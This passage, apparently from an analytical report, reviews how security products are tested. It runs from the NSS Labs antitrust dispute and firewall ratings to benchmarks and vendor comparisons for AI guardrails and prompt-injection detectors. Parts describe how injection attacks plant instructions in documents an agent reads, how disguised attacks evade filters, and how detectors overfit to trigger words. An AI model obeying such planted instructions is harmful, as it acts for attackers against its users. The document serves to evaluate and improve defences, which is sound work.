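NSS Labs refused to follow the standard, and in September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's summary in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, NSS Labs alleged that several vendors met in San Francisco in February 2017, the month of the Falcon report, and agreed to have AMTSO write a standard and then to boycott any tester that ignored it. NSS Labs also alleged that three days before AMTSO adopted the standard, Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed AMTSO's members to say that Symantec would use it for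 all the private tests it commissioned and would not deal with testers who did not follow it.

NSS Labs and AMTSO each had a reasonable argument about the standard. NSS Labs said advance notice let vendors tune their products to the test, which would give customers an inflated picture of their protection. AMTSO said testing is more likely to be fair if the tester and vendor discuss the product and the method beforehand. Sophos voted for the standard, and ESET voted against it.

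The earlier disputes support both arguments. Tencent's growing list of program names shows how a vendor can use its knowledge of a lab's tools, and Falcon's retracted score shows how a test can go wrong when the vendor has no agreed way to check the configuration. A tester can address both problems by disclosing the dates, product version, settings and scoring rules in the test plan while keeping the attacks secret. Disclosing the dates still carries a risk, because any vendor that runs part of its product on its own servers, including a guardrail vendor, could make detection stricter for those weeks.

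NSS Labs had outside support on the separate question of whether vendors dominated AMTSO. American law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims if no single interest group controls them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. AMTSO had admitted that its vendor members outnumbered its testers. The department pointed out that even a 70% voting requirement does not show agreement between groups if one group has nearly all the votes.

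The judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019 without deciding whether AMTSO qualified for that protection. She ruled that NSS Labs had not shown how ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, or how much power the vendors had in the market. The standard was also voluntary, and NSS Labs was still testing without it. But if Symantec wrote what NSS Labs alleged, a lab that wanted paid work from Symantec had to follow the standard anyway.

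NSS Labs had settled with CrowdStrike by then. It filed an amended complaint against the others in October, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), and dropped the case on 3 December. No court ever tested the evidence for a boycott. NSS Labs (2019) said it dropped the case because AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced and vendors were working better with testers. AMTSO demanded its legal fees and said the lawsuit "never should have been filed", according to Law360.

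### NSS Labs closes and returns

A private equity company took over NSS Labs in 2019 and closed it in 2020, according to a Futuriom article reproduced by NSS Labs. CyberRatings.org continued to rate firewalls. Its *2021 Enterprise Firewall Ratings Chart* (2021) gave eight of 11 products a grade of AA or AAA. By 2023 CyberRatings.org was using NSS Labs' old labels of Recommended, Neutral and Caution, and its results varied much more.

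NSS Labs relaunched in 2025 and now runs tests for CyberRatings.org, a nonprofit that publishes its reports for free. Vikram Phatak heads both organisations. NSS Labs also sells testing services to vendors, including help with "competitive product positioning". Buyers should know about these sales, although the test results have been mostly unfavourable to the large vendors.

CyberRatings.org tested cloud firewalls in early 2025. Raynovich (2025), in *CyberRatings*, reports scores of almost 100% for Check Point, Fortinet, Juniper, Palo Alto and Versa. The firewalls that Amazon, Microsoft and Google build into their cloud platforms all scored 0%, according to SC Media's *Native cloud firewalls failed security tests, report finds*.

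In November 2025, CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs published test results for seven firewalls that companies install in their own offices. The tests used 3,326 exploits, 11,311 malware samples and 5,752 variants of evasions, which are techniques for disguising attacks. Overall effectiveness ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. Most products detected more than 99% of undisguised exploits and malware, so evasions accounted for much of the spread.

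The scores for disguised exploits depended heavily on how the lab counted. Fortinet's firewall missed one variant and scored 60%, but it would have scored 99.98% if all 5,752 variants had counted equally. Cisco's scored 40% after one failure, and Palo Alto's scored 0% after failures in two layers of network traffic.

NSS Labs was right not to count every variant equally, because an attacker who finds one working disguise can use it for many exploits. Guardrail tests have the same problem, since a way of hiding text that gets past a filter may work for any malicious instruction. But the weights are still the lab's choice, and a buyer who sees only "0%" could wrongly conclude that Palo Alto's firewall blocked no attacks, when it blocked most undisguised ones.

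The revived lab also replaced the price measure with accuracy on legitimate traffic, using 6,481 samples. Cisco's accuracy was 80%, which NSS Labs took to mean that the firewall wrongly blocked legitimate traffic a fifth of the time. That would follow only if the samples resembled a customer's ordinary traffic. They were probably harder to classify, because a firewall that blocked a fifth of ordinary traffic would be close to unusable.

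Check Point, Juniper and Versa received Recommended ratings, and Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto received Caution. Fortinet and Palo Alto issued fixes and asked for retests, and 20 days after the first results, both had moved up to Recommended. NSS Labs praised their speed and argued that a vendor's response deserves as much attention as its score. Quick fixes help existing customers, but the lab also observed that firewalls tend to lose their resistance to evasions over time, because later engineers neglect the code or new features break it.

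### Two sets of scores for one cloud firewall test

SecureIQLab, which has since started testing AI security products, published a comparison of 12 cloud firewalls on 19 March 2026. It installed the products on identical Amazon cloud servers and ran about 4,500 attacks in 59 categories against each one. The lab itself paid for the test. The products' security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5% (SecureIQLab, 2026).

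*ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report*, SecureIQLab's web page for the full report, gives different scores, with a smaller spread and a lower average. *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026), an article by the news aggregator BriefGlance, gives a range that matches that smaller spread.

| | Press release | Report page and BriefGlance |
| --- | --- | --- |
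| Lowest score | 36.3% | 44.81% |
| Highest score | 98.5% | 99.07% |
| Spread | 62 points | 54 points |
| Average | 66.7% | 64.55% |

At least some of the scores must have changed, or the two sets combine the results in different ways. The difference is not a misprint, because the figures within each set are consistent. Only 11 of the 12 vendors completed the test, according to the report page, but leaving one product out cannot have raised the highest score.

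Neither the press release nor the report page explains which. A vendor may have successfully disputed the scoring. Under the rules SecureIQLab published for its next firewall test, a change made after a dispute applies to every vendor, so one dispute could change every score in the table. The second set is probably the one to use, since it matches the report page and the figures Palo Alto was quoting two weeks later. But a lab that revises its scores should say what it changed. A buyer who compared a product's score from one set with the average from the other would get a meaningless result.

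The test followed AMTSO's standard. John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer and formerly of Virus Bulletin, said in the press release that the standard is meant to show whether a lab applied its method equally to every product. The standard does not cover whether the attacks matter to a particular buyer.

Palo Alto Networks had the highest score and advertised it in *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door*. The headline compares its firewall with the average of all eleven products, including its own. The other ten averaged about 61%, so the headline slightly understates the gap. Other parts of the advertisement claim more than the evidence supports.

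- It says that Palo Alto beat "the next closest vendor by nearly 20 points". In a blog post, Palo Alto Networks (2026) describes the same gap more carefully, as its lead over the next product in the "Leader" tier, which scored 79.52%. SecureIQLab assigns tiers partly on ease of operation, so a product outside that tier could have had a higher security score.
- A footnote says that the result "directly validates" services that power the company's whole range of firewalls. SecureIQLab tested one of them, a virtual firewall for the cloud.

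The second claim is hard to reconcile with NSS Labs' results. In tests run from July to October 2025, SecureIQLab gave Palo Alto's virtual firewall 100% for resisting evasions. In November, NSS Labs gave one of the company's physical firewalls 0% for exploits disguised by evasions.

Both scores may be correct, because the products and the attacks differed. The evasions that decided NSS Labs' score altered how traffic was split up and delivered. SecureIQLab's category included encrypted attacks, malware that keeps changing its code, and intruders who use a computer's own tools. A buyer who saw "evasion: 100%" in one report and "evasion: 0%" in the other would have to read both test methods to learn that "evasion" meant different things.

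### Vendors leave MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also ran an annual evaluation in which its staff imitated known hacking groups and recorded what each product detected at each step. MITRE published the detailed results without an overall score or ranking.

This left buyers to decide which results mattered to them, but vendors produced their own summaries and advertised scores of "100%". A vendor with several measures to choose from can usually find one that suits it. Suppose one product records some trace of all 100 steps of an attack but raises an alarm for only 60, while another raises an alarm for 95 and misses five entirely. The first vendor can advertise 100% visibility, although the second product would probably be more useful to a security team with no time to search through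 logs.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participants in the evaluation for business products fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto publicly withdrew from the 2025 round.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted some of the blame. He said MITRE tried to make the test harder every year so that vendors would improve their products to prepare for it, but "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A harder test takes more engineering time and makes an embarrassing result more likely, and the participation figures alone cannot show which of these effects kept vendors away.

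If vendors who expect to do badly stay out of a test, the remaining products will look better than the market as a whole. NSS Labs avoided this by testing products without vendors' consent, but that contributed to a lawsuit and to a result it later withdrew. MITRE formed an advisory council in February 2026 to support ATT&CK and its evaluations over the long term.

### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

SE Labs announced a new test, PIVOT, on 15 September 2026. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto and Sophos have publicly joined, and all five had previously taken part in MITRE's evaluations. Palo Alto's decision to join suggests that it had not given up on difficult public tests in general, although its priorities may have changed in the intervening year.

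From July, a team of ethical hackers at SE Labs' laboratory in London imitated state-backed groups and criminal gangs. They followed each attack from beginning to end, and SE Labs planned to finish testing in October. The lab intends to distinguish between three outcomes:

- the product identified malicious activity;
- it interrupted the attack before significant harm was possible;
- it detected something but still let the attacker gain more privileges or move further through the network.

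A single detection rate would count all three as successes, so this should tell buyers much more about how well they would be protected. It would also suit agent security products, because an alert after an agent has forwarded the salary emails does not prevent the loss.

SE Labs is also giving the underlying evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester, which advise companies on technology, so they can check it before publication. Edwards said security chiefs would therefore not have to take the lab's conclusions on trust. This improves on a confidential report, but buyers will still depend on the analysts unless SE Labs also publishes the evidence.

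Vendors will also see their results before publication, so they can find and fix gaps in their products. SE Labs expects to publish in January 2027. If it reports only how the products perform after those fixes, buyers will not learn how well the products handled attacks their makers had not yet seen.

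## The first scores for guardrails, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have published benchmarks for guardrails since about 2023, mostly of two kinds. In a labelled-text benchmark, the tester sends the guardrail a mixture of malicious and harmless items and counts how many of each it blocks. In a simulated-agent benchmark, an agent works through tasks and the tester checks whether the attacker's harmful action happened. The same guardrail can score very well on one kind and very poorly on the other.

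### Blocked text and prevented harm

BIPIA, a labelled-text benchmark from 2023, consists of emails, tables and programming answers, some with attacks inserted. AgentDojo, from 2024, simulates agents that handle office work, banking, travel and Slack messages.

1. The tester gives the agent one of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file.
2. The tester plants an instruction for a harmful task in something the agent will read.
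3. The agent works on the user's task, and the guardrail can intervene. In *StepGuard* (2026), for example, it checks each action before the tool runs.
4. The tester records whether the agent completed the harmful task and whether it completed the user's task.

Testers use the harmful completions to calculate the attack success rate. They also report utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, to identify guardrails that block everything.

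Suppose an AI model obeys 30 of 100 attacks. Guardrail A detects 90 of the attacks, but the model obeys all 10 that A misses. Guardrail B detects only 60, including all 30 that the model obeys. A detects more attacks, but 10 succeed against A and none succeed against B. If the model obeyed a different set of attacks, fewer might succeed against A than against B.

AgentDojo became the standard test, and defences began to score well on it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. AgentDojo's documents also rarely contain legitimate instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. A real agent has to follow some of them, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

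Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 longer tasks, each containing at least one instruction that the agent needs to follow. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, cut utility to nearly zero. AgentDyn's 560 attack cases combine 28 harmful tasks with the 60 user tasks and use one style of attack by default, so they are less varied than 560 separately designed attacks would be.

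*AutoDojo* (2026) builds on both benchmarks and covers ten defences and five models. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) took its attacks from a public challenge, where participants adapted them as they went, instead of from a fixed list. Attacks have succeeded far more often in adaptive tests than in fixed ones, so a good score on a fixed benchmark is best read as an upper limit on how well a defence works.

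### Harmless text with suspicious words

A guardrail can score well on attacks by learning that words such as "ignore" are suspicious. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for this called NotInject. They found words much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had an AI model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. They checked the sentences by hand, and the final set has 339.

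Each of the four open detectors tested wrongly blocked more than 40% of these prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, wrongly blocked far fewer but was weaker at detecting attacks.

Li and Liu, who created the test, also built InjecGuard, the detector with the best overall results. Newer guardrails have also done well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates from zero to 10.6% on NotInject, depending on the guardrail and the number of trigger words. But those guardrails screen for harmful content in general, so their results aren't evidence that injection detectors have improved.

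InjecGuard and PIGuard seem to be the same detector, since their scores were identical on everything they were tested on in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026). Its makers designed it to avoid false alarms, but it wrongly flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. It had been tested on sentences in NotInject, but agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations.

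### Rankings that change with the text

Liu compared 15 open detectors on BIPIA and on the tool outputs of two simulated-agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the latter of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task, once in a clean environment and once with attacks planted, and labelled any output that differed as malicious. No agent ran, so the results are detection rates, not attack success rates.

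Each detector gives a text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to block the text. For each test, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items. The first three columns of figures show the attacks detected at that threshold. The last column shows how often each detector, at its default threshold, wrongly flagged AgentDojo's clean outputs.

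| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | False positives, default threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |

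If we pick two of the 15 detectors at random, the one that does better on BIPIA also does better on AgentDojo only about half the time, so BIPIA scores are little help to a buyer in predicting which will do better on AgentDojo. Even the two agent benchmarks agree only loosely on detection. They agree much better on false positives, where two detectors rank in the same order roughly five times in six.

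False positives also disrupt a larger share of an agent's tasks than of its outputs. ProtectAI's second detector wrongly flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, but it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task involves 3.5 outputs on average and Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of them.

Liu's absolute numbers may not carry over to real agents, whose tools return messier text, and the study includes no commercial services. But a detector that changes rank this much between two simulations could easily change rank again in a buyer's own system.

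### How far scores fall on unfamiliar prompts

PIGuard's makers published its training data, so Liu could check it for test items. The data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. All the BIPIA attacks in the data came from the training half. Removing that half from the test lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The remaining attacks were new to PIGuard, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

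Seeing an attack's wording in training helped much less. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. It detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs's makers had trained it on text that looked like tool outputs. It led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between them and the parts of its training data that contained planted instructions. A buyer who asks only whether a vendor trained on the test items could therefore miss the larger effect of training on items of the same form.

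Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar effect across 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, an agent security vendor, but tested classifiers built for the study rather than products. Researchers usually mix all the datasets and hold back some prompts for testing. Under this method, one classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead held back one whole dataset at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%, so wrong orderings rose from 4 to 88 per 1,000. Across four underlying AI models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

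The classifiers may have been recognising datasets instead of attacks. Another classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin could not prove that this caused the drop, because removing the suspicious features from one classifier hardly changed its results.

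*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop in accuracy on newly written prompts. Young tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best result on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for an IBM guardrail that classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

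Some of these drops are misleading, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were. This change in mix lowers the score of any guardrail that rarely blocks anything. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it would have scored about 27% on the new set even if it had caught harmful prompts at the same rate as before. Qwen3Guard did catch a smaller share of harmful prompts, falling by the same arithmetic from about 90% on the public set to only about a third on the new one.

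Young acknowledges that this still doesn't prove Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on the public prompts. The new prompts looked like ordinary business or research requests and were probably harder. There were also few of them, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

Other evidence of memorisation is weaker still. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's second detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen test. But the attacks in the unseen test were plainly harmful requests, and the detector is designed to detect prompt injection. Fomin also found that it caught none of the harmful requests, so the zero probably reflects the detector's purpose. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, written by a security vendor's researchers, warns that many public datasets mix harmful requests with prompt injection.

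### Lakera's closed test set

One way to prevent contamination is to keep the test items secret. Lakera, the startup behind Lakera Guard, did this with its Prompt Injection Test (PINT), released in 2024. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that detector makers have overfitted to every public benchmark so heavily that the scores are uninformative. PINT has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, real chat messages, public documents and harmless text that resembles an attack. Lakera promises never to train its product directly on any of them.

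Rivals have to take much of PINT on trust, although Lakera calls it "a neutral way" to evaluate detectors like its own. Some of the attacks come from Lakera's private database, so Lakera Guard could have trained on similar ones without breaking the promise. PIGuard's results on the test half of BIPIA show how much training on similar attacks can help. Outsiders also cannot check the labels, and even careful labs make mistakes, as antivirus vendors' successful objections to samples show.

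The test items are also no longer secret from any vendor whose servers have processed them. Lakera planned for updated versions of PINT, which would limit this problem. An outside body could hold the items and check the labels, but it would also need to replace the items.

### DKnownAI Guard against three rivals

In April 2026 Caizhi Tech, a Beijing company, published *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares its DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Vendors had published such comparisons before. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared several guardrails, including one from Enkrypt AI, the researchers' employer. The DKnownAI paper gives enough detail to examine its comparison closely.

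1. The authors drew 1,018 items at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests.
2. They reviewed every item by hand. The datasets had labelled all of them malicious or harmful, but the authors judged 166 to be harmless and kept those to measure false positives.
3. They sent each item to all four products.
4. They converted each product's response to "blocked" or "allowed" and compared it with their own label.

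The first column of results is recall, another name for the detection rate. The second is the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that a product allows.

| Product | Malicious items blocked (of 852) | Harmless items allowed (of 166) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
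| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

Much of this is better than usual for a vendor. The vendor named its rivals, reported both kinds of error with the raw counts, and used people's judgement instead of copying labels from existing products. It also published its rule for counting a response as blocked, so readers can spot problems with the rule.

But DKnownAI Guard's lead is very small. It allowed one more harmless item than Amazon's product, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 166. It missed 30 malicious items, while Lakera's product missed 40. If the 40 included all of the 30, the gap would be hard to explain by chance. If the two products missed entirely different items, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper gives only totals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

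Labelling errors could also have changed the winner. Suppose 11 of the items labelled malicious were really harmless, and DKnownAI Guard blocked them while Lakera Guard allowed them. Correcting those labels, about 1% of the total, would put Lakera ahead on both measures. The authors do not say how many people labelled the items or how often they agreed. Even if they label honestly, employees of a guardrail maker may judge danger by the same criteria their product uses. A neutral tester would have at least two outsiders label each item without seeing any product's verdict, and would publish the disputed items.

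The blocking rules differed between products. For Lakera Guard, only a high-confidence detection counted as a block. Counting lower-confidence detections as well might have raised its detection rate above DKnownAI's, but with more false positives. For Microsoft's product, any harmful-content score above zero counted. That is the strictest possible setting, so changing it could not have raised detection of harmful content, but might have reduced false positives. A neutral tester would compare detection at the same false positive rate, as Liu did, and let each vendor check its settings beforehand.

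The 166 harmless items don't represent normal traffic either. They all came from datasets of harmful prompts, and the authors rightly say that products will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary text. DKnownAI Guard wrongly blocked 9.6% of them. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, and a company couldn't use any rate in that range to predict how many ordinary emails it would lose. Predicting that would require testing the product on many thousands of ordinary messages and tool outputs.

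All eight datasets were public, and the authors do not say whether they had trained DKnownAI Guard on any of them. Its rivals may have been trained on them too. Lakera's documentation lists two of the eight, ALERT and ToxicQAFinal, as datasets for testing guardrails. Such training could therefore have raised several of the scores without necessarily favouring DKnownAI, and a test on new items would remove the doubt.

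Despite its title, the comparison also provides little evidence about agents, because it tested the products on labelled text without running an agent. Many of the items were requests for hateful, violent or pornographic content. It has no separate score for instructions hidden in documents, so a buyer cannot tell how the products would handle the poisoned email in the salary attack. A neutral tester would report each type of attack separately and run some in a simulated agent, with and without each guardrail.

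The best-supported finding is that DKnownAI's and Lakera's products blocked more of these items than Amazon's and Microsoft's did. Each gap is at least 69 items, which is too large to be explained by luck or a few doubtful labels. The authors also had no obvious reason to favour Lakera.

Flawed figures for commercial products still have some value, because independent researchers often cannot get better ones. Palit and Woods (2025) identified 13 guardrail products but evaluated only seven, because makers of proprietary products would not take part. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

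### Adversa's rating of 100 agents

In June 2026 the Israeli company Adversa AI published security ratings of 100 AI agents and advertised them as "independent" in a press release, *AIRQ* (2026). The ratings cover the agents themselves, including any guardrails built into them. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated system of AI models collects public documents about each agent, uses them to score the agent and checks its own work. People then review any results the system flags and approve the final list.

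Adversa AI did not attack the agents it rated in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, which states that the rating is not a penetration test or hands-on audit. SecurityWeek's headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, gave readers the opposite impression. Adversa also says it has low confidence in its scores for input and output guardrails, because it often has to infer them or rely on vendors' claims.

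The overall score is

B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

where A measures how exposed the agent is to attack, B how much damage it could do if compromised, and D how strong its defences are. When D is 7, the score equals B. An agent with adequate defences that could do a great deal of damage (B = 8) therefore gets 8, which Adversa's guide labels "minimal risk". An equally well-defended agent that could do little damage (B = 2) gets 2, or "critical risk". Adversa designed the score to reward capable agents with matching defences, but a buyer who read it as a measure of safety could choose the more dangerous agent.

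The claim of independence is also doubtful. Adversa sells attack testing and runtime protection for agents, and its listed contributors include CrowdStrike and Cisco AI Defense, which also sell protection. All three benefit from the finding that only 11% of the agents were both capable and well defended. But Adversa publishes its formula and weights, so outsiders can check and criticise them.

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) report in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* that only 17% of the points they awarded for defences had public evidence behind them, such as published research or code that outsiders could inspect. The other 83% rested on vendors' documentation or on inference, so the ranking of defences mostly reflects what vendors say about themselves.

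## The first test plans for agent security products, 2026

In March 2026, SecureIQLab published a plan to attack guardrails from many vendors and compare the results. NSS Labs released a test method in April, and AMTSO drafted guidelines in June for testing any product that protects agents. As of early December, neither lab seems to have published a comparison. Buyers can still learn from the plans, because a score depends heavily on choices the lab makes before testing.

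### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that the lab considered testing. They include Lakera's guardrail (now owned by the firewall maker Check Point), Fortinet's FortiAIGate and Google's Model Armor. Amazon, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Straiker are not on the list, so the test would not check CrowdStrike's advertised 99% or Straiker's 98.1%.

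The lab planned to work in five steps.

1. It builds applications around a language model and fills them with documents and invented personal data. It also plants canary values, made-up secrets that prove a leak if they turn up in an answer.
2. It installs each product in a separate environment, with the vendor's recommended default settings and no custom tuning.
3. It tries a few simple attacks to check that the product intercepts traffic and writes logs.
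4. It runs the full set of attacks, partly with scripts and partly by hand, and repeats each test case.
5. It sends each vendor its own results. The vendor has two weeks to dispute them, and the lab retests a product if the vendor can show that the configuration was wrong.

The second step could lead to a familiar dispute. SecureIQLab wants default settings, but it also wants every relevant protection switched on. These requirements conflict if a vendor ships a protection switched off, as SonicWall did with its firewall in 2011. The lab promises to disclose any departure from the defaults, so buyers should look for those disclosures in the results.

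Each product sits between the application and the model. It inspects the user's question and any retrieved documents before they reach the model, and the model's answer before it reaches the application. The test scenarios follow that path.

| Group | Scenarios | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 8 | direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks disguised by translation or encoding, oversized prompts |
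| Output | 13 | extraction of confidential data, malicious code in an answer, invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | documents with hidden instructions or false information |
| False positives | 8 | security training material that discusses prompt injection, a 16-digit number that is not a payment card |

The false positive scenarios are well chosen because they contain the kind of harmless text that guardrails tend to block. But SecureIQLab does not say how many items each scenario contains, so buyers cannot tell whether the test could measure a low false positive rate.

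Few of the 24 attack scenarios resemble the salary attack. Three involve instructions planted in content: indirect injection, data disclosure through an embedded injection, and a poisoned document. A fourth, "excessive agency", checks whether the product stops an application from running a plugin it should not run. If all 24 counted equally, a product could fail these four, pass the rest and still score 83%. SecureIQLab says it will weight its scores by risk and relevance to businesses, but the plan does not give the weights.

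The lab also excluded standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. A product that only evaluates an agent's actions, as Capsule Security's does, would probably fall outside the test. SecureIQLab's comparison would therefore be useful to a company choosing a filter for a chatbot that searches internal documents, but much less useful to one choosing a product to secure an agent that can send email.

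Most of the attacks are predefined, although the lab's staff also attack by hand. CIO Influence quotes Ahmed Garhy, SecureIQLab's head of engineering, as saying that the lab's platform uses AI to generate and adapt its scenarios to keep up with new threats. That should keep the attacks current, but in an adaptive test the tester also studies what a particular product blocked and changes the attack to get past it. SecureIQLab sets no budget for this, so readers of the results couldn't tell how hard the testers had tried to beat each product.

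### What the scoring rewards

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, 25% for one that it only logs, and 0% for one that it neither blocks nor logs. Before any weighting, this is the same as

score = 0.75 × share of attacks blocked + 0.25 × share of attacks logged

Suppose four products face the same 100 attacks.

| Product | Attacks blocked | Attacks logged | Attacks that succeed | Score |
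| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 80 | the same 80 | 20 | 80% |
| C | 75 | 100 | 25 | 81% |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25% |

Among the first three, the more attacks a product lets through, the higher it scores. Product A stops everything and comes third.

Giving credit for logs is defensible. A security team that never hears about a blocked attack cannot find out who sent it or what else the attacker tried, and companies in regulated industries may have to show auditors what happened. However, product D gets a quarter of the points even though it stops no attacks.

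The lab separately scores operational efficiency, or how easily a company can install and run the product. Two of the six criteria for this score, incident response and forensics, depend largely on good records, so a product with excellent logs gets credit for those logs in both scores. Publishing the share of attacks blocked and the share logged separately would let buyers apply their own weights.

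### A missing comparison and a published score

SecureIQLab funds its own comparison and sells vendors the right to use the results in marketing. A vendor can ask to leave for only three reasons: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not generally available, or the lab decides that publishing would not serve the public interest. This is much stricter than MITRE's evaluations, which vendors could simply quit. The lab can also buy a product if its vendor does not volunteer.

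The timing is less strict, because a vendor can ask to leave until the dispute period ends and so can see its own results first. "Public interest" is also vague enough to cover many requests. If the lab agrees to a request made that late, it lists the product as "Tested, not published", so buyers at least know that a result exists.

AMTSO's listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gave 20 July 2026 as the due date for the results. SecureIQLab had told the press it was aiming for Black Hat, a security conference in early August. No results seem to have appeared by early December. The plan allows the lab to move its dates because of vendors' availability, repairs or the disclosure of newly found flaws, so the delay does not show that any product did badly. Anyone who later checks whether the test followed AMTSO's standard will need its test number, TP193.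 The plan itself gives TP158, which SecureIQLab uses elsewhere for its cloud firewall test.

One of the 18 vendors, F5, already has a score from the lab. On 23 March, the day SecureIQLab notified vendors about the comparison, F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. F5 calls the test "100% Independent & Objective", but it was commissioned. On its download page, F5 says that it engaged SecureIQLab for the test but had no part in designing or running it. The page gives no false positive rate, which is also missing for CrowdStrike's 99%.

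F5's announcement also describes a second SecureIQLab test, which is more informative because it includes a comparison without the guardrail. F5's web application firewall alone was 19% effective against attacks on language models. Adding the guardrail raised that to 97%, a gain of 78 percentage points.

The two tests gave different results for prompt injection. F5 reports that its products blocked 99.33% of these attacks in the first test and 95% in the second, so the share they missed was about seven times as large in the second. Some of this could be chance, because the second test had only about 2,000 attacks and harmless items in total, and many of those had nothing to do with AI. But the same lab got a different result with a different set of attacks, which is a good reason not to treat 98.36% as a fixed property of the product.

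F5 also says that it uses SecureIQLab's evaluations to help refine its products. If the lab's comparison includes some of the 19,679 attacks, or similar ones, F5 will have had practice that its rivals may not have had. There is no evidence that the lab plans to do this, but it should say in the comparison which vendors it has tested privately and whether any attacks overlap.

### AMTSO's draft guidelines

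AMTSO dated its draft 18 June 2026 and labelled it version 0.1, for review. Fourteen people from testing labs and security companies contributed, including Luis Corrons, who had criticised Cylance's sample files in 2017 when he worked for Panda. None of them represented a vendor on SecureIQLab's list, so the companies with the most to gain did not write the rules and have made no commitment to follow them.

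The draft's main principle is that a tester should judge whether the user was protected, regardless of how the product works. In the salary attack, a prompt filter that removed the hidden line and a tool-call control that stopped the outgoing email would both get full credit. The tester has to follow the attack from the poisoned message to the final action, because a tester who looked only at the message would conclude that the tool-call control had missed the attack.

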